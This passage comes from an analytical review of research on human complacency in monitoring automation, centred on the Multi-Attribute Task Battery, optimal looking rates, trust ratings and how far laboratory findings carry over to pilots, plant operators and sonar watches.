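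To find the three cost curves, Bagheri and Jamieson had people look at one window at a rate set by a metronome and measured their performance. Five people did this for tracking and three for fuel. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the results for each task because a few extra looks help little when a person hardly looks at all or already looks almost constantly.

The best strategy was to look at the target every 1.5 seconds, the gauges every 4.3 seconds and the tanks every 8.5 seconds. According to the model, a person who did this would perform almost perfectly on all three tasks, so Bagheri and Jamieson questioned whether the gauges needed automating. They treated this strategy as a point of comparison, not as a target for participants, who also have to look down at the keyboard.

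The pilot measurements may make the job look too easy. A person who attends to one window in time with a metronome doesn't have to decide where to look next, remember what the pumps were doing or recover their place after an interruption. The model also assumes evenly spaced looks, although Bagheri and Jamieson themselves expected people to check the tanks more often when the fuel was near a limit.

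A more basic difficulty is that the optimal interval between looks at the gauges is almost the same at both levels of reliability, 4.3 seconds at 87.5 percent and 4.4 seconds at 56.25 percent. This is largely because the researchers based the penalty on the share of failures missed, so missing both of two failures counts as much as missing all of seven. If they had used the number missed, a participant with reliable automation would have had less to lose by looking away.

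Suppose a participant switches from looking every 20 seconds to every 10, at regular intervals. This takes 30 extra looks in a ten-minute block and raises their detection rate from 50 to 100 percent. At 56.25 percent reliability, they find 3.5 more failures on average, or one for every nine extra looks. At 87.5 percent, they find only one more. If the automation is 99.7 percent reliable and malfunctions occur at the 1993 rate, someone who looks every ten seconds looks about 1,250 times for each failure.

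Whether those looks are worthwhile depends on the consequences of missing a failure. In the battery, a miss has no consequences for the participant because the gauge resets itself. If complacency means monitoring less than the automation's reliability warrants, a standard that hardly changes with reliability can't show whether people with reliable automation are complacent, so the researcher first has to decide how serious a miss is.

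### What the eye movements and trust ratings showed

Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to the eye movements from their replication. By the model's measure, people with constant, highly reliable automation had the worst pattern of looking, and the difference came from the gauges. Their looking at the gauges was significantly worse than the optimum, but the two variable-reliability groups showed no significant difference from it. All four groups tended to look at the target less often than the optimum and at the tanks more often.

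The comparisons with the optimum are less certain than they appear. Each group had only six people, but the tests have 44 to 50 degrees of freedom, so the researchers must have counted several blocks from the same person as independent. The comparison between the groups doesn't have this problem, and the groups differed very clearly in how they looked at the gauges.

Like the gaps between looks, the model's costs rose over the first three blocks and then fell. By the eighth block, after 70 minutes, the group with constant high reliability was looking at the gauges about as efficiently as the others. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that this was evidence against complacency, which should grow as people spend more time with reliable automation.

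That conclusion depends on an extra assumption about how complacency develops. In Moray's sense, people are complacent while they look less often than the optimum, whether or not they later improve. The group was therefore complacent for roughly the first hour, if one accepts the optimum. Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledged that its low rate of looking could be read as complacency.

In the replication, published in Vincenzi's conference volume, participants also rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own performance on a ten-point scale after each half hour. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but the test had only about a 30 percent chance of finding a difference, so this is weak evidence that they trusted the automation equally. People who trusted it more left longer gaps between looks (a correlation of 0.34) and detected fewer failures (−0.39).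 Trust may have made them look less, but people who seldom look also see few failures, which gives them more reason to trust the automation.

The group with constant high reliability had the least confidence in its own monitoring, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. These participants knew that the automation was imperfect, and the screen did not show when they had missed a failure. Bagheri and Jamieson suggested that the participants suspected they were missing some failures, which may be why they later began to look more. Such doubts hardly fit NASA's old definition of complacency as self-satisfaction.

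### Looking often enough and still missing

The same group's detection rate stayed significantly below the others' even after their looking improved. One possible reason is that the model uses each person's average rate of looking, which can hide long gaps. For example, a participant might repeatedly look at the gauges three times within two seconds and then not again for 28 seconds. They would look every ten seconds on average but catch only 40 percent of failures that last ten seconds.

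Researchers can avoid this problem by using the individual gaps. If g is the length of each gap between looks and L is the time limit, the detection rate that a person's looking makes possible is

possible detection rate = Σ min(g, L) / Σ g

In the example, the gaps are 1, 1 and 28 seconds, so the result is (1 + 1 + 10) / 30, or 40 percent. If the participant's actual detection rate is also about 40 percent, the long gaps between looks explain the misses. If the participant looked often enough to detect 80 percent of faults but detected only 50 percent, they must have looked at some faults without responding to them.

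Eye-tracking data can't establish why a participant missed a failure, because the participant may look at a gauge while planning the next pump change. Senders and colleagues distinguished overt sampling, in which an observer can see the eyes move, from covert sampling, in which attention shifts with no outward sign.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a task that makes it easier to distinguish failing to look at information from looking at it without taking it in. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which nine kinds of malfunction could occur. When one did, an automated aid gave a diagnosis, which the participant could check before acting on it. Each of the system's readings stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, and then remained visible for ten seconds. To verify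 most diagnoses, participants had to open two to four particular readings, depending on the fault.

This provides a standard without requiring a theory of how often people should look. A participant who accepts a wrong diagnosis from the aid after opening only one of the three readings needed to verify it has checked too little. In two earlier studies from Manzey's group, between 21 and 75 percent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not opened all the readings they needed.

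A minority made the error even though they had opened all the necessary readings. Manzey and colleagues identified two possible reasons for the error besides incomplete checking. Some people may notice that the readings contradict the aid and decide to believe the aid anyway. Others may open the readings without taking them in, which the researchers compared to looking without seeing. Only incomplete checking is complacency in Moray's sense.

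The method works better for checking a diagnosis than for monitoring a gauge. A diagnosis comes with an alarm and a fixed list of facts that would confirm it, whereas a gauge can fail silently at any moment, so the participant never finishes checking. Researchers could still cover the gauges in the battery until the participant presses a key, which would give them an exact record of every look without an eye tracker. But looking would take more effort, so people would probably do it less, and the detection rates would not be comparable with those from the usual display.

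### Competition for attention

Parasuraman and Manzey accept much of Moray's argument in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Like his, their definition of complacency depends on a standard for how often to look, but it also requires an effect on performance. Someone who looks too seldom but happens to catch every failure is complacent by Moray's definition but not by theirs.

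Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attribute complacency to competition between manual and automated tasks for attention. They also use attention to link complacency to automation bias, in which people follow an aid's wrong advice or fail to act because the aid gave no warning. In their model, both result from the interaction of the person, the situation and the automation.

This account fits the finding that people monitored the gauges well when that was their only task. It fits less well with the 1996 group that had only a simple task and monitored poorly. The account also does not show that people who attend to the manual tasks are making a mistake. If tracking matters more, they are right to move their attention to it. The account explains where attention goes, but a researcher still needs a standard to decide whether the gauges got too little of it.

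### An explanation by learning

In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000) tried to explain the findings without appealing to operators' attitudes. They used a connectionist model, which is a network of simple units joined by links whose strength changes with experience. The network reproduced the decline in monitoring under automation, the effects of variable reliability and task complexity, and the benefit of occasionally returning the task to the operator.

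Applied to the gauges, the general idea is that each time the computer corrects a fault, the participant sees a shifted pointer that needed no response. After many such experiences, the link between seeing a shift and pressing a key weakens. A period of manual control strengthens it again, because every shift then needs a response.

Bagheri and Jamieson drew on a 1963 paper by Jerison and Wing to suggest that finding a failure rewards people for looking. Someone who looks every 4.3 seconds makes about 140 looks in a ten-minute block. If the block has seven failures, about one look in 20 is rewarded, but if it has two, only about one in 70 is. People with reliable automation may therefore stop looking because they so rarely find anything.

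However, learning from the average number of failures can't explain all of the 1993 results. People whose automation missed seven malfunctions in every block monitored poorly, even though they had the most failures to learn from and so should have done better than the variable group. To reproduce that result, a model needs a mechanism by which changes in reliability themselves keep people alert. A model that predicts poor monitoring whenever reliability is constant would then fit the original data better than it fits the Toronto replication.

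The network reproduces the pattern of misses but has no self-satisfaction, so the pattern alone isn't evidence of a state of mind. This result doesn't show that people learn the same way, and it doesn't answer Moray's question, because a person can learn to look too seldom, too often or about as often as they should.

### What a study has to measure

A researcher who has recorded only detection rates can say that people missed more failures when the automation was reliable. To call those people complacent, the researcher also needs a record of when they looked at the gauges and a standard to compare it with, chosen before seeing the data. The standard should account for the time limit, the priorities in the instructions, the demands of the other tasks and the consequences of a miss. Because reasonable standards differ so much, it is best to calculate more than one. For example, someone who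 looks at the gauges every seven seconds looks too seldom by Bagheri and Jamieson's optimum, but more often than necessary if one regular look every ten seconds is enough.

The combination of looking and detection then determines which description fits:

| Looks at the gauges | Failures detected | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than the standard | Few | Complacency by both Moray's definition and the 2010 one |
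| Fewer than the standard | Nearly all | Complacency by Moray's definition only |
| As many as the standard | Few | Looking without seeing, faults that are hard to see, or chance |
| More than the standard, at the expense of other tasks | Nearly all | Scepticism |

Researchers can attribute the neglect to the automation only if they also test a manual group with the same instructions and other tasks. If that group looks at the gauges just as rarely, the automation didn't cause the neglect. Scores on the tracking and fuel tasks show what participants gained by looking elsewhere. If they gained nothing, it is harder to argue that they were sensibly putting more important work first.

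Researchers need trust ratings only to support a claim about what participants thought. They should collect the ratings during the session, because a rating at the end may reflect a failure the participant has just noticed. It is more useful to ask participants how often they think the automation fails, because researchers can compare the answer with the script. Someone who believes the automation misses one malfunction in a hundred when it misses one in eight has made an unjustified assumption, which was the core of the original definition of complacency. A participant who knows the true rate but rarely checks the gauges may have decided that checking isn't worth the time.

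## How far the results carry over to real supervisory work

Ecological validity is the degree to which a laboratory result holds for the real work it represents. For the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, it depends on whether each difference between the battery and the work of pilots, controllers and plant operators makes automation failures easier or harder to detect. One difference is that participants face no consequences for missing a fault, so they have less reason to check the gauges than they would if a miss could bring down an aircraft.

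### Where the battery makes detection easier

Failures are far more frequent in the battery than in real supervisory work. Even the better automation in the 1993 design left 12 malfunctions an hour for the participant to find. In *Automation in General Aviation*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Beringer and Harris (1997) write that many private pilots have probably never seen an autopilot fail before they first have to deal with a failure alone. Because failures are so rare at work, people are probably worse at detecting them there. Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment with a single failure partly meets this objection, but half an hour without a failure is still very different from the several years that can pass without one at work.

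Sessions are also short. Peltier, Guillory and colleagues (2022) tested people for one hour in *A Cognitive Test Battery as a Performance Predictor of a Complex Task*. They point out that some military watches last several hours, and that performance may change further over that time. If people keep getting worse, results from a one-hour session overstate how many faults they would catch at the end of a shift.

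In the battery, noticing a gauge fault is nearly the same as solving it, because the participant only has to press the key for that gauge. Real operators also have to work out what has failed. Beringer and Harris describe a pilot who told air traffic control that he couldn't turn off his autopilot and was struggling with the aircraft. He crashed on the approach 45 minutes later. Investigators found the elevator trim, which sets the aircraft's resting pitch, fully nose-down, so he would have needed about 45 pounds of force to hold the aircraft level. He had probably disconnected the autopilot but not dealt with the trim. He had noticed that something was wrong, which is all a participant in the battery has to do. A detection rate from the battery is therefore weak evidence of how many failures an operator would handle successfully.

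### Where the battery makes detection harder

In the usual complacency experiment, a faulty gauge returns to normal after ten seconds. Many real faults persist or get worse until someone deals with them, so a slow operator will often find them eventually, but the important thing at work is finding them in time. The battery scores a fault found late as a miss, just like one never found, which makes detection look worse than it would if the fault lasted.

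The reset also hides the miss from the participant. Novstrup and colleagues criticise the Air Force version for this, because a participant who sees a gauge return to normal can't tell whether the automation corrected it or the time ran out. In their view, there is no point in having several tasks if people don't know they have made errors or can ignore a task without consequences. They also cite earlier work that found weaker bodily reactions in a simulator than in the real situation. Participants with nothing to lose probably monitor less carefully than professionals, although that depends on how seriously they take the experiment.

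The battery's tasks don't affect one another. If the participant misses a gauge fault, the target doesn't drift faster and the tanks don't drain sooner. In an aircraft, a fault in one system often shows up in another, which gives the pilot a second chance to notice it. But connections between systems can also hide a fault. In one malfunction that Beringer and Harris simulated, the trim ran towards its limit while another part of the autopilot held the nose in place, so at first the aircraft flew normally. Keeping the tasks independent therefore usually makes faults harder to detect than they would be at work, but not always.

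The participant also works alone, and in the original experiment the researchers had told everyone to focus on other tasks. Airline crews usually make monitoring one pilot's explicit duty, which should improve detection. A second person helps most when the two people's misses are unrelated. If each pilot detects a share d of failures, and the correlation between their results is ρ, the share that at least one of them detects is

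crew detection = 1 − (1 − d)² − ρd(1 − d)

Two pilots who each catch half of the failures will together catch 75 percent if their detections are uncorrelated, but only 62.5 percent if the correlation is 0.5. The correlation is unlikely to be zero, because both pilots have the same experience of the automation and are often busy at the same moments. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals.

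The effect of using student participants is harder to judge. Professionals need less effort for routine tasks, which leaves them more time to check the automation. Bhana (2010) reports in *Trust but Verify* that experienced airline pilots have developed strategies against complacency, but these pilots have also seen their automation work correctly for thousands of hours. Experts become complacent too, though the degree may well differ from that of students.

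Some differences between the battery and a cockpit raise detection rates and others lower them, so researchers cannot convert a rate measured on the battery into one for a cockpit. A comparison between two conditions is more likely to carry over, because most of the differences apply equally to both.

### The case for a simple simulation

Parasuraman and colleagues, who first used the battery to study automation, knew that it was a compromise. They wanted tasks that resembled what crews do in flight but also had counterparts in laboratory psychology. The program had to run on a cheap computer, record performance continuously and suit both pilots and non-pilots. Where realism and experimental control conflicted, they sought a balance "with a bias towards experimental control", at least early in the research.

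The battery's experimental control made the main comparison possible. In a real cockpit, nobody could give two groups of pilots the same number of failures at the same moments and vary only how consistently the automation behaved. Choosing control over realism suits early research but doesn't justify stopping there, and much of the research with the battery has never moved on to more realistic tests.

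A second defence is that the limits of attention are the same everywhere. Someone who is steering has to look away from the gauges from time to time, whether they are tracking a target on a desktop screen or approaching a runway. In both settings, an operator whose checks never find anything has a reason to check less often. This is a good argument for expecting an effect in the same direction in real work, but it doesn't show how large the effect will be, since training, instrument layout and the stakes all influence how people divide their attention.

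Defenders also point to accident and incident reports that describe the same pattern. Beringer and Harris describe a twin-engined aircraft that crashed during an approach near Flagstaff, Arizona. The trim was fully nose-down, and the trim warning light was on when the aircraft hit the ground. In another incident, a pilot and passenger were chatting when the aircraft pitched nose-down under autopilot control. The pilot later wrote that before take-off "I ignored the autopilot as always."

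Airline pilots describe similar habits in their colleagues. AeroSafety World (2010), the magazine that published Bhana's article, quotes a pilot with 36 years in high-performance jets whose job includes assessing other pilots. He wrote that most of the pilots he flew with didn't check the automation against "raw data" (basic instrument readings) and trusted it more than it deserved. About 16 percent of the 105 pilots' comments on automation mentioned trust.

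Such reports show that trained people can neglect to monitor automation, but not how often they do, because nobody reports the thousands of flights on which a pilot doesn't check and nothing fails. Investigators also know how the flight ended, which makes missing a light look more careless than it may have been. They usually have no record of where the pilot was looking, which Moray would require before calling anyone complacent.

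### Pilots in a flight simulator

Beringer and Harris used a more realistic setting to test how pilots respond to a failing autopilot. In their first study, 29 pilots flew a simulator set up as a Piper Malibu, a single-engine private aircraft. All were qualified to fly on instruments and had at least 300 hours of experience. They believed the study was about routine autopilot use. During a flight of about 1.2 hours, they talked to air traffic control, followed a route and looked out for other aircraft, with the autopilot on as much as possible. The autopilot malfunctioned four times, at intervals of 13 to 15 minutes.

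In one malfunction, the autopilot rolled the aircraft at six degrees a second, beyond the bank angle it should have held. Pilots rated this one of the two easiest malfunctions to diagnose. Half of them disconnected the autopilot within 8 seconds and 69 percent within 13, but the slowest took 107 seconds. At that roll rate, an aircraft starting from level flight would reach a bank of 60 degrees in ten seconds. The certification rules of the time assumed that in cruising flight a pilot would begin to recover within three seconds of detecting such a failure.

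With the battery's ten-second limit, between 31 and 50 percent of these pilots would have missed the failure, yet every recorded time ended with a disconnection. The comparison shows how much a detection rate depends on the battery's rule that a fault disappears by itself. It also shows that qualified pilots can be slow to deal with an obvious failure, so poor performance in the laboratory isn't just a sign of inexperience.

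Beringer and Harris's study doesn't test the battery's main findings. It didn't compare autopilot use with manual flying or vary the automation's reliability. Its response times include the time pilots took to decide what was wrong and find a way to disconnect the autopilot, so they are longer than detection times. The simulator also didn't move. Beringer and Harris expected that in a real aircraft, pilots who weren't holding the controls or looking outside might react sooner because they would feel the roll.

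To test the findings directly, researchers would need to have licensed pilots work under the conditions of the 1993 experiment in such a simulator, and include a manual baseline. A fault that pilots can detect only by sight, such as a slowly drifting instrument, would match the gauges better than a sudden roll. Because the fault would persist, researchers could record the whole distribution of detection times and calculate a detection rate for any time limit.

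### Attempts to make the battery more realistic

Other researchers have tried to make the battery itself more like real work. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) describes a version of MATB-II in which faults cause other faults. The four gauges represent the power supply to four of the pumps, so a gauge fault temporarily stops a pump. The two lights represent flight computers, and if both fail, the autopilot disconnects and the participant has to steer. These consequences follow after a delay of either 2 to 5 or 12 to 15 seconds. Participants also lose money for every second that any part of the system is outside its normal state.

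These changes address two of the main criticisms, because a missed fault now affects other tasks and carries a penalty. But the main outcome was situation awareness, meaning how well people perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next, rather than the detection of automation failures. The simulation stopped about every two minutes, and the 31 participants, seven of whom had flown aircraft, answered 18 questions about its state and earned money for correct answers. Someone who expects a paid test on every part of the screen has a strong reason to keep checking all of it, so these interruptions would be poorly suited to a study of complacency.

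A researcher could keep the linked faults and penalties but drop the questions. The autopilot's disconnection would then be an automation failure with a known start, and the time until the participant took over would measure detection. Because the faults are linked, the design would have to distinguish participants who noticed the failing computers from those who noticed only that the target had begun to drift.

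Novstrup and colleagues added stronger consequences. A pleasant chime followed each correct response, and buzzers and a voice announced errors. Errors could also trigger an electric shock to the forearm, at most once every 20 seconds. The researchers set the shock's strength for each person to be unpleasant but not painful. In earlier studies by the same group, people threatened with shocks said they were more concerned about their performance. In the later study, nearly half of the 11 participants asked for a stronger shock at some point, so they seem to have tolerated the shocks well.

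The researchers also built an autopilot that worked through the joystick. Normally it pushed the stick gently to bring the target back to the centre. When it failed, it pushed the wrong way and shook the stick violently. Muscle activity in participants' forearms rose, as it would in anyone holding a shaking joystick, but for at least half of the participants it also rose at various places on the face and neck, which the researchers took as a possible sign of stress or frustration.

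They did not measure whether people detected the failure, which nobody could have missed. Their feedback would also make a study of monitoring uninformative, because a voice that says "gauges" after each miss alerts participants that they have been neglecting the gauges, and they can correct this at once. Penalties could be useful without the announcements, for example if participants learned only at the end of the session how much money the missed faults had cost.

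In the standard battery, a participant can check the gauges by moving their eyes, but some supervisors, such as those in a nuclear power plant, have to walk. Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020), in *SAHRTA*, therefore gave each task its own monitor and arranged the monitors so that a participant could see no more than two at once. This could reduce detection considerably. With a ten-second limit, a participant who visited the gauges every 40 seconds and stayed for 5 would see 15 out of every 40 faults (37.5 percent), even if they never overlooked one while there.

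Heard and colleagues used the layout to test a system that automated tasks or changed how it communicated when it estimated that the person was overloaded. They measured workload, task performance and participants' ratings, but not whether participants detected automation failures. They reported better overall performance with the system, but ten of the 18 participants worked without it and the other eight were split among three versions, so there is little evidence for any one version.

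### Army aviators at the battery

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, kept the simple simulation but tested 24 qualified US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. The aviators completed four ten-minute blocks on the Army's version of the battery, in which a program estimated their workload and determined when to automate a task. The program only suggested the change in two blocks, and made it without the aviator's approval in the other two. In half of the blocks, the aviators could see a panel explaining the program's decisions.

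The researchers deliberately made the automation mediocre. They aimed for a score of 80 out of 100 on each automated task, and 85 on tracking, which is about as good as a beginner or slightly better. They called this score the automation's reliability, but it isn't the share of malfunctions the automation corrected. When the automation tuned a radio wrongly, the aviators heard static.

Vogl and colleagues measured workload, situation awareness and trust, but not how many of the automation's errors the aviators detected. In the blocks where the program took over a task without the aviator's approval, an aviator who noticed an error couldn't take the task back. The study therefore can't show whether experienced aviators catch more automation failures than students do.

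Vogl and colleagues measured monitoring as the time aviators spent looking at tasks while the computer was doing them. With the panel visible, dwell time on the automated fuel task was 33 percent when the program imposed the change and 14 percent when the aviators chose it. Without the panel, it was 18 and 12 percent. Vogl and colleagues interpret less looking as better-judged trust. A complacency researcher could interpret it as neglect, since automation that scores only 80 needs some watching. Without a standard for how much watching it needs, the figures support neither interpretation. The aviators may also have looked less when they chose the change because they handed over the fuel task mainly when it needed little attention.

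The researchers recommend hiding the panel during demanding work because they concluded that showing it raised workload and reduced awareness. Their printed averages don't fit this well, since workload ratings hardly differed between the conditions. On questions about what would happen next, the aviators scored 0.72 and 0.54 with the panel and only 0.21 and 0.36 without it, yet the researchers conclude that hiding the panel improved the aviators' ability to predict events. Designers should wait for an explanation of the discrepancy before following the recommendation.

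Vogl and colleagues tested professional aviators, which removes one difference from real work, but they acknowledge that the study's ecological validity "remains limited". The battery is less complex, stressful and dangerous than a military flight, and the aviators did it at a desk, without a helicopter's vibration. The researchers propose further tests in better simulators and then in real aircraft.

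### Simulations in which operators diagnose faults

AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system that Manzey and colleagues used, is closer to the work of a plant operator. Five subsystems keep the oxygen, pressure and other conditions in a space capsule within limits. When something fails, an alarm comes on, and the operator has to identify the cause and order the right repair. The repair takes a minute, during which the operator controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the repair was wrong, the alarm stays on and they have to try again. Meanwhile, they have to record carbon dioxide levels and confirm a communication link.

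The battery simulation tests whether operators notice a fault that has no alarm, while the AutoCAMS simulation tests whether they check a diagnosis after an alarm. A person could be good at one and poor at the other. For example, someone who responds carefully to every alarm may still never look at a gauge that has no alarm.

Insufficient checking also occurs outside the Multi-Attribute Task Battery's four-gauge monitoring task. In AutoCAMS, many participants accepted a wrong diagnosis without opening all the readings they needed, even though they knew there was a fault and had an explicit reason to investigate. But AutoCAMS takes much longer to learn than the battery, and it is still a laboratory simulation that people use alone and without danger.

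### The battery as a stand-in for a sonar watch

Some researchers use the battery in place of a real job. Peltier and colleagues, at a US Navy submarine laboratory, wanted a quick way to identify people who would make good sonar operators. Sonar operators spend long periods searching for threats such as hostile submarines, and their attention may decline. Testing recruits on real sonar equipment would be slow and expensive, so the researchers used an hour of MATB-II as the demanding task and tried to predict performance on it from ten short cognitive tests.

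The study analysed results from 24 people aged 19 to 64, and recruitment did not target any particular naval group. Their combined score for the four tasks fell by 3.38 standard units between the first and last ten minutes of the hour, an average of about 0.8 of a standard deviation per task. This resembles a vigilance decrement, but the task was much busier than a quiet watch. A light or gauge needed attention about every 6.5 seconds, or some 550 times an hour, and the pumps failed about as often. A sonar operator may search for hours without finding a hostile submarine. The decline could be due as much to fatigue from constant activity as to difficulty staying alert for something rare.

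The short tests would probably be poor predictors of new people's performance. The researchers chose the best measures from 20 candidates using the same 24 people whose performance they were predicting. Eight measures accounted for 51 percent of the differences in overall score in that group, but an estimated 1 percent among new people, which is too little to be of practical use for choosing recruits. Three measures accounted for 31 percent of the differences in how much people declined, but an estimated 10 percent among new people. Peltier and colleagues advise caution about the results.

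Even a good prediction of battery scores wouldn't necessarily predict performance at sonar. If the tests correlate with the battery at r₁ and the battery correlates with the job at r₂, the correlation between the tests and the job can lie anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

If the 51 percent is taken at face value, r₁ is about 0.71. If battery scores also correlate with sonar performance at 0.5, the tests could correlate with sonar performance at anything from −0.25 to 0.96. Finding the actual correlation would require measuring performance on the job, which this study did not do. Peltier and colleagues write that the battery was not directly representative of the job and that the tests' ability to predict real performance is unknown.

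In their study, overall performance was almost unrelated to how well people kept it up over the hour (a correlation of −0.09), so selecting people by their battery scores won't necessarily find those who will still be attentive at the end of a watch. The study also had no automation failures for people to detect, so its scores don't show who would become complacent.

### Which conclusions are safe for which work

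The battery's results apply best to a person who controls something by hand while a computer monitors a display that gives no alarm when the computer fails. A private pilot flying alone is one example, and the operator of a remotely piloted aircraft can be another. In such work, people will probably check the automation less after it has worked well for a long time, and catch fewer failures than they would if they were doing the task themselves. A designer should not count on them to catch a silent failure within seconds. Estimating how many failures they would miss requires tests with the real equipment and realistic failure rates.

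The same expectation is reasonable for each member of an airline crew, but not for the crew as a whole, because the battery has no second person, division of duties or cross-checking procedures. Researchers who want to know whether a crew would catch a failure need to test crews and record whether both members miss the same failures.

In control rooms where alarms signal most faults, the battery's results apply mainly to faults without alarms. Simulations such as AutoCAMS are a better guide to whether operators will check a computer's diagnosis. If operators have to walk between displays, detection rates measured on a single screen probably overestimate how often they will notice brief faults.

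Sonar watches and security screening differ more from the usual complacency experiment, because the operator may have only one task, in which case competition from manual tasks can't explain missed targets. People who had only the gauges to watch monitored them well, but Molloy and Parasuraman's group with a simpler single task monitored poorly, so it isn't safe to assume that sonar operators and security screeners will monitor well. Tests for this kind of work should use the real display, rare targets and sessions as long as a real shift.

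An employer should not use the battery to choose operators unless its scores have predicted performance in that job. Group averages can show that a type of automation makes monitoring worse even when individual scores are too unreliable to predict which applicants will monitor well.
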